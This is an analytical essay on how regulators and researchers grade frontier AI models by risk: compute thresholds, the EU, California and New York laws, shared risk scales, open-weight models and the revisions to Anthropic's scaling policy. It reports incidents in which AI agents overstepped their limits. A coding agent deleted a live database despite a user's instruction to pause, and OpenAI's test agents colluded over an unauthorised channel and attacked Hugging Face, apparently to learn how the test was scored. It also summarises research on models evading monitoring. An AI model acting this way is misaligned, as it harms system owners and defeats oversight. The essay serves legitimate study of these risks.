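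The Commission first used its powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty others received questions about copyright and training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes such requests as a step before any formal investigation.

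The Commission's language has been stronger than its actions. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

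In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

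The European Commission is also considering closer inspection. Its *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access like that of its staff. Participants will discuss which systemic risks such evaluators can assess, what they may publish and when a company may redact their findings.

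Virkkunen has suggested a simpler rule. In Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she said that companies' warnings about extinction might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This rule would be much stricter than the Act, and it would give companies a strong reason to stop calling their models dangerous. Anthropic cited the same incentive problem when it rewrote its policy.

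### American laws and a voluntary accord

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and some states have since passed their own laws.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European one, and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Most of its duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford the duties, but it doesn't indicate what a model can do. A new company with rich investors and few customers could train a very dangerous model and have only the lighter duties.

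SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the same harms as OpenAI's compliance document, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
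- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

California therefore recognises escape from human control as a route to catastrophe, but only if it could cause deaths or damage on that scale in one incident. Anthropic's scenario of a model that secretly tampers with its successor fits this definition poorly, because the tampering would do no immediate damage and the eventual harm might come through many separate events.

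A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The developer may set several tiers of thresholds, but the law does not require tiers or define any. The framework must also cover risks from models used only internally. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for companies this large.

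New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same compute threshold and revenue test. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. New York will also have a dedicated oversight office, and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

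President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press and Forbes reports that month. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it does not create a legal class of models.

### China's grading by use

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose second version appeared in September 2025, recommends grading risk by three factors: where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The same model could therefore get a low grade in a game and a high one in a power station. This method accounts for the difference between a model and a system better than a compute threshold does, but an assessor needs to know how people will use the model, which is often unclear before release.

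The framework is guidance and has no penalties of its own. China's binding rules mostly apply to types of service, such as public chatbots, rather than to levels of catastrophic capability.

### Why legislators chose computation

A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, according to the Act's recitals, training a general-purpose model takes so much planning that a developer should know in advance whether the model will cross the threshold. A regulator can therefore learn about a model months before anyone can test it.

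A FLOP count is also harder to dispute than a capability assessment. Companies can choose different cut-offs on the same test, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in virology, but two engineers with the same training records should get nearly the same FLOP count.

But outsiders do not have those records. Uuk describes an open letter warning that the strictest European duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computation developers use.

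A more serious problem is that the computation needed for a given ability falls over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, abilities that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in one year need only 3.3 × 10²⁴ the next and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. A developer could then match a model that was above the threshold two years earlier while staying far below it. Pinsent Masons raised this problem in connection with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for training strong models cheaply.

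The effect on risk depends on the type of danger. If defenders have used the two years to fix the software flaws that the older model could find, the new model may do little damage. But a model that could help make a pathogen would still be dangerous if vaccines and stockpiles had not improved.

The threshold does not count computation spent when people use a model. An attacker who has a model try many times to break into a system is more likely to succeed, but the model's training computation stays the same. The threshold can also miss small specialised models, such as those trained on biological data.

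Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the threshold is only a first filter. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) recommends using training computation as "a floor, not a ceiling". According to the paper, this measure is less accurate than general benchmarks and tests of dangerous capabilities, but it is the cheapest of the three. Under the proposed scheme, tests of dangerous capabilities would count most in deciding which models belong in the top tier.

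Filtering by training computation is useful when most dangerous models are among those trained with the most. Suppose developers release 1,000 models, ten of which are dangerous, and a regulator can examine only 30. If the 30 models trained with the most computation include nine of the dangerous ones, examining those 30 would find nine, while examining 30 chosen at random would find 0.3 on average. But the regulator would miss the tenth, and that model alone might be able to cause a pandemic.

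This is a good defence of using computation to decide which models to examine first. It is a weaker defence of current laws, because a filter needs a reliable second stage, and under these laws that stage is mostly the developer's own assessment. European law at least lets the Commission correct errors, by designating models below the line and accepting arguments against designating models above it. Toh and Jain consider legal thresholds authoritative but "slow and coarse", and would prefer an independent body to certify each model's tier. That would address the developer's conflict of interest, but the certifier would find models as hard to test as everyone else does.

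### Existential harm in official schemes

None of these laws classifies models specifically by their potential for existential harm. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes serious harm that can spread widely, whether to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Extinction would qualify, but so would much smaller harms, and a developer's legal duties do not increase with the number of people its model could kill.

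*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an international expert report from the China-based World Internet Conference, includes "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" as one of its five categories of harm. It defines these as widespread harms that are difficult to reverse and could threaten humanity's long-term survival, mainly through loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The report defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold.

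For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the option to shut a system down. But it describes the conditions that could trigger existential risks as poorly understood, which would make those thresholds hard to set. Its recommendations have no legal force, and it states that they do not represent the position of any country.

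## One scale for different kinds of model

Companies define their levels differently, so a regulator can't use them to tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. Some research groups have therefore used one set of tests to grade models from many developers. Others have proposed scales that would cover any AI system.

### Eighteen models in three zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, have written a framework that sorts models into three zones. A *green* model is suitable for routine deployment with continued monitoring. A *yellow* model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is *red*, its developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk. To assign a model to a zone, analysts consider what it can do, who or what might turn that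 ability into harm, and the setting in which people use it.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives results for 18 models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o4-mini and several small models that anyone can download. It rates none of them red.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | all green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | all green |
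| Self-replication | most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between agents | no zone assigned |

A common scale can reveal patterns that a company testing only its own models would probably miss. For example, all the models rated yellow for self-replication or deception were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Safety scores for cyberattack, persuasion and collusion also gradually worsened in newer models.

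The zones are still hard to compare with companies' levels, even when the names match. For "uncontrolled AI research", Shanghai AI Lab tested whether a model would pretend to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Anthropic's and OpenAI's research thresholds concern how much a model speeds up research. A model could be in Shanghai AI Lab's green zone and far above both companies' thresholds, because a model that doesn't hide its aims can still greatly speed up research.

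The biology result shows another difficulty. Thirteen of the 18 models were *open-weight*, meaning their developers had published the weights. If "most" means at least ten, at least five of the models that might have been yellow were open-weight. A yellow model needs controlled deployment, which the developers of these models could no longer ensure.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests for 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models could solve easy and moderately difficult hacking challenges but consistently failed those that required long plans. They usually succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at recovering from errors. The testing ended in January. By September, OpenAI's Astra had worked for 29 hours to produce an attack on a real browser, so the January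 results were a poor guide to what the best models could do.

Governments can also provide a common test. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published a comparison of how far leading open-weight models are behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. If one institution gives every model the same tasks and tools, companies can't make their results look better by choosing an easier test. The gap between open-weight and frontier models also indicates how long defenders have before an ability that one company can restrict becomes available to everyone. Even with a common test, someone still has to decide which scores are dangerous.

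### One number for loss of control

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, reduce a model's potential for escaping human control to a single score. They used 29 tests to measure three factors: misaligned motives, such as a tendency to seek power; the capability to cause harm; and the ability to evade monitoring. They then multiplied the results:

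loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion.

Multiplying the three factors reflects the view that a model is dangerous in this way only if it has all three. The result can rank a less capable model as more dangerous than a more capable one. With factors from 0 to 1, a very capable model with few bad motives might score 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, while a mediocre model with worse motives might score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. That ranking makes sense if the concern is that a model will act against people on its own. It could be badly wrong for misuse, because a terrorist already has a motive and would prefer the more capable model.

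Huang and colleagues tried to test whether a scale's scores predict anything, which has never been done for most scales in this field. They ran 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, through 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it achieved a harmful objective and GPT-4.1, an older model, reviewed the record without noticing. The correlation between the models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

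This is encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The score was also much worse at predicting how a particular model would do in a particular scenario. That correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for only about a third of the variation.

The tests and the simulations also overlapped heavily. Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the list they had used for the score. In one of their published examples, the instructions told the model to carry out the misconduct, so a failure there could reflect obedience as much as a motive of the model's own. The results are good evidence that tests needing few resources can predict the outcome of more demanding simulations, but much weaker evidence about real loss of control.

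Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities but that GPT-5.2 failed less often, which they attribute to how well each model evaded monitoring. A scale based only on general capability would have put both models at the same level. The reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen models had both better capabilities and stronger misaligned motives than the ordinary versions. Developers who grade only capabilities would miss the difference in motives.

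### Scales with a few dimensions

General scales are meant to avoid long lists of tests. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a scale with four levels. The institute borrowed the name and much of the content of the first three levels from Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and added a compute threshold to the top two.

| Level | Compute | What the system can do | Condition for release |
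|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | none | Poses no meaningful catastrophic risk, like a chess program | none |
| ASL-2 | none | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful | safety audits by national authorities |
| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or has low-level autonomy | national authorities approve a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
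| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Could help to enable AI that does all valuable mental work as well as human experts | an international agency certifies a formal proof of safety |

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from 2025, shows how the two triggers can give different results. It has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. By the usual formula, its training would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only after about 450 trillion tokens (10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰)). Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens to train the much larger Qwen3-max, according to Liu and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 is therefore almost certainly below ASL-3 on compute.

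Its capabilities arguably place it in ASL-3. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, an updated version of the model completed about half the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks require tools and several steps. Someone has to decide whether that amounts to "low-level autonomy". If it does, nearly every capable model of 2026 is in ASL-3 or above, and the level doesn't help a regulator choose which of them to worry about.

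At the top level, ASL-4, a developer would have to prove formally that the model is controllable, shares human values and has a kill switch that nobody can remove. Nobody has produced such a proof for a large language model, so in practice ASL-4 is a ban. A ban may be the right policy for such systems, but the scale presents it as a safety standard that a careful developer could meet.

Smith and Leiss (2026), in *The CASX Framework*, use four dimensions and intend them specifically for existential risk:

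- **Capability:** the ability to solve new problems in many fields without special training.
- **Autonomy:** how far the system pursues goals and carries out long plans without a human in the loop.
- **Scale:** how widely people have deployed it and how much computing power it uses.
- **Access:** its connections to critical infrastructure, financial networks or machinery.

The framework's *Companion Website* argues that intelligence is a poor trigger for regulation. It recommends starting oversight automatically when these factors cross set thresholds, but proposes no values for the thresholds. European rules on industrial accidents work in a similar way, applying when a site holds more than a certain quantity of a hazardous substance. A company can't dispute a quantity that anyone can weigh, but autonomy has no agreed unit of measurement.

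Smith and Leiss give five stars to OpenAI's o3 for capability, Claude 4.5 with a software development kit for autonomy, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models for scale. They justify o3's rating by its reasoning and its success on a difficult science exam, which are only part of their definition of capability. If five stars is the maximum, they also can't rate the much more capable models that OpenAI has built since any higher than o3.

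Applying all four dimensions to real models takes a lot of judgement. Suppose a rater used a scale from 1 to 5 to compare DeepSeek-R1 with Astra as it was in August 2026, before its release. Astra might get 5 for capability and autonomy. But it would get only 1 for scale, because nobody outside OpenAI was using it, and perhaps 2 for access, because OpenAI was restricting its research jobs. DeepSeek-R1 might get 3 for capability, 2 for autonomy, 5 for scale and 3 for access, since users can connect it to whatever they like. The result depends on how the rater combines these invented ratings:

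| Way of combining the ratings | Astra before release | DeepSeek-R1 | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.25 | 3.25 | neither |
| Product | 50 | 90 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Highest rating | 5 | 5 | neither |
| Number of ratings of 4 or more | 2 | 1 | Astra |

OpenAI couldn't rule out at that time that Astra was Critical for cyberattack, yet two of these rules give it the same rating as a model that had been public for more than a year, and another wrongly ranks it lower. Scale and access cause most of the problem because they describe what people have done with a model so far. They are relevant to the danger a model poses today, but a developer deciding whether to release it needs to know what would happen afterwards. A rater who scored Astra as if OpenAI had already released it would get a very different result.

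Including access usefully separates systems that share a model, such as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. It also gives developers a way to lower the danger by cutting a model's connections to the outside world, without making the model less useful at everything.

### Models with uneven abilities

Rating a model with one number works best if a model that is good at one thing is about equally good at others, but AI models' abilities are often uneven. The table compares the results of Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Shanghai AI Lab's general capability tests, both with reasoning switched on.

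| Test | QwQ-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 90.0% | 87.1% |
| Tasks with several steps and tools (GAIA) | 8.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain average of all 11 published scores | 65.1% | 71.7% |

Claude was seven times as successful as QwQ at the work that most resembles what an autonomous hacker or an escaped model would have to do, even though their averages are fairly close and QwQ is better at mathematics and programming. Grading both models by their average, or by a mathematics exam, would greatly overestimate QwQ as an agent.

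Caputo and colleagues warn that capability tests can miss risks from such "jagged" profiles. The obvious remedy is to grade each dangerous ability separately, as most companies do, and base safeguards on the highest grade. Separate grades are less simple than one number, but averaging the dangers is wrong when one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe.

The extreme case is a specialised model, such as one trained on genetic sequences that can help to design a more transmissible virus but can't hold a conversation. Smith and Leiss's four-dimension framework would give it a low capability rating because it can't solve problems in many fields. Its autonomy and access would also be low, and only a few hundred biologists might use it. It could get the lowest rating on every dimension and still be more dangerous than a popular chatbot. Anthony Aguirre's proposed tiers, which use autonomy, generality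 and intelligence, would have a similar problem because the model has almost no generality.

The Future of Life Institute's scale does better in this case. A system belongs in its third level if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, however narrow the system is. Assessors would still have to know that the model existed, and a compute threshold might not alert them to it. Caputo and colleagues say that developers can usually forecast a large general model's abilities from its computation, data and design, but that this is harder for models specialised in fields such as biological research.

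RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have made a separate index for biological AI tools. This is sensible, because the questions that matter for a general model, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or tries to evade monitoring, hardly apply to a program that outputs protein designs. But the two kinds of model also need assessing together, because a general model that can operate a specialised one could give a novice abilities that neither model provides alone.

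### Models that nobody can recall

A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapt the three zones to this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI developed the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. It accompanies a July 2026 update of the general framework.

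Their central claim is that an open-weight model should cross a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. In the earlier example with 20 attackers a year, safeguards that denied help to 18 of them raised the largest allowed factor from 1.5 to 6. Once the weights are public, the safeguards can't deny anyone help, so the limit falls back to 1.5.

Tse and colleagues point out that most of these attackers wouldn't have to remove the safeguards themselves. They divide users into four groups, from ordinary people who can only run existing software to teams with resources comparable to a developer's. A closed model's developer can try to limit access to some of these groups, but publishing the weights gives all of them access. One skilled team can then remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else. The largest models are a partial exception because running and retraining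 them takes expensive computers.

Removing safeguards is often easy. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training, and in which attackers got the model to write those examples. Developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but researchers reversed some of the best methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. The difference between a model's behaviour with and without safeguards also grows with its size. If a large open model and a small one behave equally well in tests, the large one may therefore behave worse once its safeguards are removed.

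Testers should grade an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. Tse and colleagues want developers to retrain their own models for biological or cyber misuse before release and measure what the retrained models can do. An attacker might still try something the developer didn't think of.

The most durable safeguard may be to remove dangerous material from the training data, because an attacker can't reactivate knowledge that a model never had. Models trained on filtered data have resisted hostile retraining much better than models that developers patched afterwards, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. Filtering doesn't help if the attacker supplies the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a library of papers. It also works better for some dangers than others, since a developer can remove papers about pathogens, but a model that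 is useful for programming will probably learn much of what a hacker needs.

The framework changes the yellow zone most. A closed yellow model can stay available behind filters and checks on users. Tse and colleagues recommend releasing an open one in stages, or giving only vetted people access while the developer considers whether to publish the weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Security partners tested the model first, more people then got access through Z.AI's own service, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time to fix flaws the model can find. The protection from the earlier stages ends once the weights are published, so staging is more useful against cyberattacks than against a biological danger that will take years to defend against.

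Tse and colleagues also let the threshold depend on how well society could withstand the harm. A model rated yellow in a world with poor screening of DNA orders might be green if screening were good. This is right in principle, since the aim is to prevent harm. But they recommend "holistic judgment" rather than a separate test for each factor, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about a whole society's resilience. Published weights are also available in every country, so the least prepared country arguably matters most, at least for dangers that cross borders, such as a pandemic.

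They recommend heavier or lighter checks depending on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model well below the frontier would need only a simplified evaluation. This is reasonable if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, but the safeguards on closed models may prevent that. The frontier also moves so fast that a model could be well behind it and still have all the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Opus 4 in 2025. A fixed baseline would avoid this problem.

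The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. But if an open model turned out to have dangerous aims, users could switch off their own copies and nobody could withdraw or correct all of them, while a company with a closed model could at least try. The lack of evidence makes the size of this risk uncertain, which is a poor reason to leave it out of a framework meant to handle irreversible decisions.

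Open weights also have safety benefits. Outside researchers can study how such a model works, check the developer's claims and build defences that run on their own computers. These benefits don't make a model less capable of harm, so they shouldn't lower its level on the scale, but they are relevant to whether a developer should publish a model at a given level.

### When many agents act together

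A model's grade can also leave out dangers that come from the rest of the system. The World Internet Conference describes a July 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database after a user had told it to pause changes. The harm depended mainly on the agent's access. In response, the platform separated development databases from live ones, which made the same mistake less dangerous without changing the model.

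A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking ability. METR reported the following month that there were about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

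Tests of one agent at a time could miss such behaviour. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way to contact the others and proposing an attack. If testers ran a single agent 100 times, they would have a 90% chance of never seeing this (0.999¹⁰⁰). But among 1,200 agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one does it (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰), and the others then only need to follow. These numbers are invented, and the real agents weren't independent after they had started communicating, but the number of copies clearly matters as well as the behaviour of each copy.

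Grading the model was still worthwhile, because an agent has to be good at hacking to help break into a company, and testing one agent can measure that skill. But such a test can't show whether agents will find a channel, whether a proposal will spread among them, or whether monitoring will detect many small actions that look harmless separately. The same model used by one person in a sealed environment would have had the same capability level but posed much less danger.

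Shanghai AI Lab had already encountered this problem in 2025. It tested whether groups of agents would cooperate to commit fraud, but didn't assign a zone for collusion because it considered collusion a risk of the whole system, which nobody can assess from a model's capabilities alone. This was sensible, but it means a model could be green in every other area and still be part of a dangerous group.

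Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that tests of individual models carry some information about groups. In simulated scenarios where several AI systems cooperated to get around restrictions, the correlation between the models' scores and their failure rates was 0.64, the highest of the four scenario types. But in the published example, one agent tricks another into sharing its login, so we can't assume that a score would predict the behaviour of 1,200 agents equally well.

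A grader could deal with this by assessing the model together with a stated way of using it, including the number of copies, their tools and how they can communicate. A developer that went from ten agents to a thousand would need a new assessment. These assessments would be expensive, and no outsider could test every arrangement that customers might invent. They are more practical for the developer's own largest deployments, where a failure could also affect the next model.

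### Whether everyone should use the same scale

Caputo and colleagues argue for a "gold standard" that every developer would use to sort models into risk tiers. Their main reason is that society bears the combined risk from all AI companies. If each company defines its levels differently, a government can't add up the risks, tell which models contribute most or compare how well different safeguards work. It also can't easily find out which companies have adopted good practices. A standard would give governments, companies and the public something specific to debate, even if the first version was imperfect.

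They also think that the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies now make that decision whenever they choose a threshold. With a common scale, a government could set one limit for everyone, which would also make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by choosing a laxer threshold.

The case against a single scale is that nobody yet knows which approach works best. Caputo and colleagues accept that the science is immature and that differences between organisations have encouraged innovation. The field's history supports this concern. The Future of Life Institute's scale used Anthropic's numbered safety levels, which were among the most developed ideas available in 2023. If governments had written those levels into law, developers might still have to follow a scheme that Anthropic no longer uses for future abilities.

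If companies share a method, it can also fail for all of them at once. Suppose five companies each use a different method, and each method has an independent 20% chance of overlooking a particular danger. The chance that all five overlook it is about 0.03%, compared with 20% if they all use the same method. Using different methods only provides this protection if a company that notices the danger tells the others. Otherwise, the companies that missed it could still release dangerous models.

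The choice of baseline makes agreement difficult even among companies that want it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the view of an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of its members' frameworks cover at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. But the frameworks differ on whether to measure risk against a fixed point in the past or against what other models already make possible.

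The Forum warns that a moving baseline invites "risk creep", but that a fixed one could hold a company back if its competitors use weaker safeguards. It leaves the choice open and suggests that common industry practices might help. Better measurement alone won't resolve this, because the disagreement is about who should bear the consequences of other companies' recklessness.

The arguments for variety are much stronger for levels and safeguards than for how companies report their evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI use the same virology test but different cut-offs, so their labels are hard to compare. If both reported the raw score, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and how they counted refusals, anyone could apply either company's cut-off to either company's model, even if the companies disagreed about what counts as dangerous. A standard report could also state whether the weights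 are public, how many copies the assessment covers and which year's tools provide the baseline.

Common reporting would show where the companies disagree about evidence and where they disagree about how much risk to take. It wouldn't give Caputo and colleagues everything they want, because a government would still have to convert test scores into expected harm before it could add up the total risk.

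The World Internet Conference similarly wants evaluations to produce evidence that others can compare, interpret and review, and it favours mapping existing frameworks onto one another over replacing them. It also wants countries to share incident reports, which would help with dangers that no model's grade had captured, like the one at Hugging Face. But fewer than 30% of the 24 countries examined in the report had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

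## Keeping the levels valid as capability rises

A scale that suits today's models may not suit next year's. Developers usually define a level before anyone has built a model that reaches it, so they have to guess which abilities will matter and how to test for them. Anthropic published nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and its explanations of the changes show where some of the earlier guesses went wrong.

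### From labels for models to labels for safeguards

In its first policy, Anthropic acknowledged that its higher AI Safety Levels described systems nobody had built, and compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined the lower levels in detail, left the higher ones largely undefined, and planned to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.

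In 2023 a level could refer to a model or to the protections around it. In October 2024 Anthropic restricted the term to protections and introduced separate capability thresholds for models. If a model became dangerous in one field, Anthropic could then add only the safeguards that ability required, instead of moving the whole model up a level as under the old scheme.

In March 2025 Anthropic also gave up its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" (changelog reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). Suppose a level groups help with biological weapons, skill at AI research and the ability to survive and spread without human help. A model might have the first ability years before the other two. Its developer would then have to guard against dangers the model didn't pose,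 or leave it at a level that understated the danger it did pose. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The February 2026 rewrite went further and stopped listing the safeguards that future levels would need. According to Williams and Freund, the older versions had covered two levels beyond current capabilities, although Anthropic never clearly defined the standards for the higher one. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument for safety instead. Such an argument is easier to keep up to date than a list of controls but harder for an outsider to check, because two experts may disagree about whether it is strong, while anyone with access can see whether a company has installed a particular control. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment.

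### Five versions of the AI research threshold

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated AI research.

| Date | What would cross the threshold | Problem with the earlier policy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | It had no threshold for AI research, which could outpace Anthropic's ability to assess new risks |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: doing all of an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating progress | One threshold covered two very different abilities |
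| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Anthropic found preset levels far more ambiguous than it had expected |
| April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or a doubling of the rate of progress | "Two years in one" could mean doubled progress or doubled productivity |
| July 2026 | The same, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI | AI that merely made up for a slowdown would have counted |

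Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had separate thresholds for a model that could do a junior employee's job and one that could transform the whole field. The split made sense because a model might reach the first long before the second. But the lower threshold soon became difficult to apply, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped it and kept only the higher one.

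The clarification in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) makes a large difference to the result. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a 3-fold gain in an ordinary year, for a 9-fold scale-up, and doubling the rate of progress makes that 81-fold. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, computing power still triples. Doubling the pace of algorithmic work would then improve algorithms 9-fold, for a total of 27-fold, which is well short of the 81-fold threshold. To reach the threshold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary progress in one.

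The July change matters when progress would have sped up or slowed down even without AI tools. Suppose the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much was 9-fold a year. In one case, progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold. In another, a surge of investment would have raised it to 27-fold, and AI tools raise it to 81-fold.

| Wording | AI offsets a slowdown (3-fold becomes 9-fold) | AI adds to a boom (27-fold becomes 81-fold) |
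|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | not crossed | arguably crossed |
| April 2026 | crossed | not crossed |
| July 2026 | not crossed | not crossed |

In the boom, progress is twice as fast as it used to be but only about a third faster than it would have been without AI. Doubling that second rate would have meant 27 × 27 = 729. Three wordings written in less than five months could lead to three different sets of answers about the same facts.

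The July text also has a small change that Anthropic doesn't mention in its explanation. In April, it was enough that the trend "could lead" to still greater acceleration. The July text requires this to seem likely, which is harder to show.

Anthropic regards the threshold as an early warning. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's main concern in its August report is a scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. If an ordinary year brings a 9-fold gain, a thousandfold gain is a little over three years' progress in one (9^3.14 ≈ 1,000). The warning comes at two years' progress in one, so there may not be much time between the warning and the lower end of the danger, especially if progress keeps accelerating. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add an earlier threshold that is easier to measure, though the entry-level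 threshold, which was earlier, had not proved easy to measure.

### Other thresholds that changed

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". The February version covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new version covers models that can stand in for a scarce world-class specialist, and weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

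The revision lowered the required harm but narrowed the kind of help that counts. A model that made an expert team three times as fast without replacing anyone might have crossed the old threshold but would be below the new one. thezvi considers the missing specialist a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

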